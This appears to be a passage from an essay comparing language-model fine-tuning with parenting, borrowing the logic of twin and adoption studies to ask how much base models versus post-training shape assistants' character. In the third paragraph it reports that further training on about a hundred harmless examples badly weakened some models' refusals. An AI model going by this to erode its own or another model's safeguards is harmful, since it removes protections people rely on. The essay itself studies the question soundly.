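Fine-tuning recipes can also differ far more than ordinary homes do. A study that samples only a narrow range of recipes will make fine-tuning seem less influential than it can be, just as a twin study does with parenting when it samples a narrow range of homes. One forum commenter, who thought that parents pass on most of their values without trying, still guessed that paying parents to raise piano lovers would increase the proportion of such children from about 3 per cent to 35. The figures are invented, but the idea is sensible. A twin study would never detect such an effect because hardly any family organises a childhood around a single trait, whereas companies organise whole training runs around one. Fine-tuning can therefore change more than ordinary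 parenting does, but it will explain more of the differences between commercial models only if companies' recipes differ, and many companies pursue the same helpful, harmless assistant.

Children resist their parents and choose much of their own environment. Toddlers go through a stage of refusing what they are told to do, and children pick friends and hobbies that suit them, partly for genetic reasons. In supervised fine-tuning, a model receives the same examples in the same order whatever its tendencies, which should also make fine-tuning stronger than parenting. The base model's tendencies have more influence in reinforcement learning, because the model writes the answers that training then scores, so its most frequent habits get the most chances to earn a reward. But the model's choices matter only while the training lasts, whereas a child's continue to matter for decades.

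Parenting and fine-tuning also differ in what happens afterward. Twin researchers are usually interested in adults, who have had years to move away from their parents' influence. A released model stays as fine-tuning left it unless someone trains it again, so the effects of fine-tuning should look larger than those of parenting measured at age 40. If someone does train it again, the effects of the original fine-tuning should look smaller than those of parenting. An adult who was brought up to be honest may avoid dishonest company and so protect the habit, but a downloaded model can't choose its next dataset. Further training on a hundred harmless examples has been enough to badly weaken some models' refusals.

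The remaining difference is that developers choose the data for every stage and can move material from one stage to another, whereas parents do not choose their children's genes. This affects the meaning of the question more than its answer. Anthropic teaches its models its constitution partly through documents that resemble pretraining text, and Olmo 3's midtraining data includes instructions. As developers move more of this material earlier, fine-tuning has less left to change and its measured effect shrinks, even though developers gain control over the finished model's character. A company that filters its pretraining corpus carefully probably also takes care over post-training, much as parents pass on their genes and also choose the books in the home. Comparing finished models therefore cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

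### Borrowing the method and the warning

The design of twin and adoption studies carries over to models better than their results do. Cross-tuning works like an adoption study in which no agency chooses the placements, and researchers don't have to assume that both copies of a model were treated equally, because they can give them identical data. Turkheimer noted that no one has found pairs of people with exactly the same experiences, but researchers can fill this gap with models by fine-tuning two different base models on the same examples in the same order. If they also test the models beforehand, the resulting similarity would measure the effect of shared experience about as directly as the similarity of identical twins raised apart measures the effect of shared genes.

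The word "inherit" can mislead because, as Gamma and Liebrenz point out in *Rethinking heritability*, "heritability" refers to two very different concepts. Behavioural geneticists use it to mean the share of variation in a trait that is due to genetic differences, while a more common biological concept has the same name. The number of fingers on a hand can have low heritability in the behavioural geneticists' sense even though genes build the fingers, because most people have the same number and many of the exceptions are due to accidents.

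Miller's readers had the same difficulty. One asked what to conclude from a heritability of 70 per cent, given that "70 per cent of the trait is genetic" is wrong. Byrnes listed some legitimate uses for such a figure, such as guessing from family history how a child will turn out, or judging whether an ordinary change in parenting is likely to have a consistent effect on what children are like as adults.

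Writers on AI also use the word in both ways. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what a fine-tuned model takes from its base, including its knowledge, tokenization, cultural defaults and range of opinions. It adds that fine-tuning usually changes only a small fraction of the information in the weights. Most of this is reasonable as a description of what passes from one model to the next, although training on WildChat quickly changed the political stances of the models that Bhatia and colleagues tested. But this doesn't show that base models explain most of the differences between assistants. If every company pretrained on the same copy of the web, base models could explain almost none of those differences, even though every assistant would still have learned what honesty is from that copy.
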